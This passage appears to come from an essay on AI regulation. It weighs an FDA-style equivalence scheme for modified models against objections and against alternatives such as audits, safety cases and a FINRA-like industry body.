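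*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* suggests that a company that modifies a model could show that its version meets the same safety benchmarks as the original, just as a generic drug maker shows that its drug is equivalent to the brand-name one. Minor updates might need little or no oversight, while major ones would need a full evaluation.

The comparison with generic drugs is weaker than it looks, because two models with equal scores may share nothing comparable to an active ingredient. A generic has the same active ingredient as the original, so a few measurements can support a conclusion about everything else it does. Sorting updates into minor and major also requires knowing how much behaviour has changed, and new post-training can look minor until someone tests the model.

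The AI Now Institute (2024) objects that regulators may find it impossible to identify in advance all the harms a base model could cause. It thinks the FDA's approach fits specific applications best and that financial regulation, which attends to systemic risk, may be a better precedent for base models. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) says FDA reviewers can still assess most AI devices because the devices are narrow and use fixed algorithms, but it questions whether this will remain true for devices that adapt or generate text.

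This objection is strong against a single clearance for "general assistance" but weaker against reusing evidence for a defined hazard. After a developer adds an email tool, a regulator could accept an old test of pathogen knowledge without listing every harm the assistant might cause.

Writers on safety cases tend to borrow methods of argument rather than a licensing system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) contends that developers should base their safety cases on established engineering practice and maintain them throughout a system's life. An argument written only for release would not show which claims to re-examine when a tool or a set of weights changes.

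The dispute is also political. In July 2026 Sriram Krishnan, the White House's outgoing AI adviser, ruled out formal licensing (PYMNTS, 2026, *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'*). That October the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called for an FDA-style approval system (Shibu, 2026, *He Helped Create Modern AI*). Gadinis (2026, *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*) prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator under White House control. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* discusses a body modelled on FINRA, through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves under government supervision.

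These proposals differ mainly in who should set and check the standards. An auditor or an industry body might be more independent or more expert than a government agency, but it would have no better way to tell which old results still apply to a retrained assistant.
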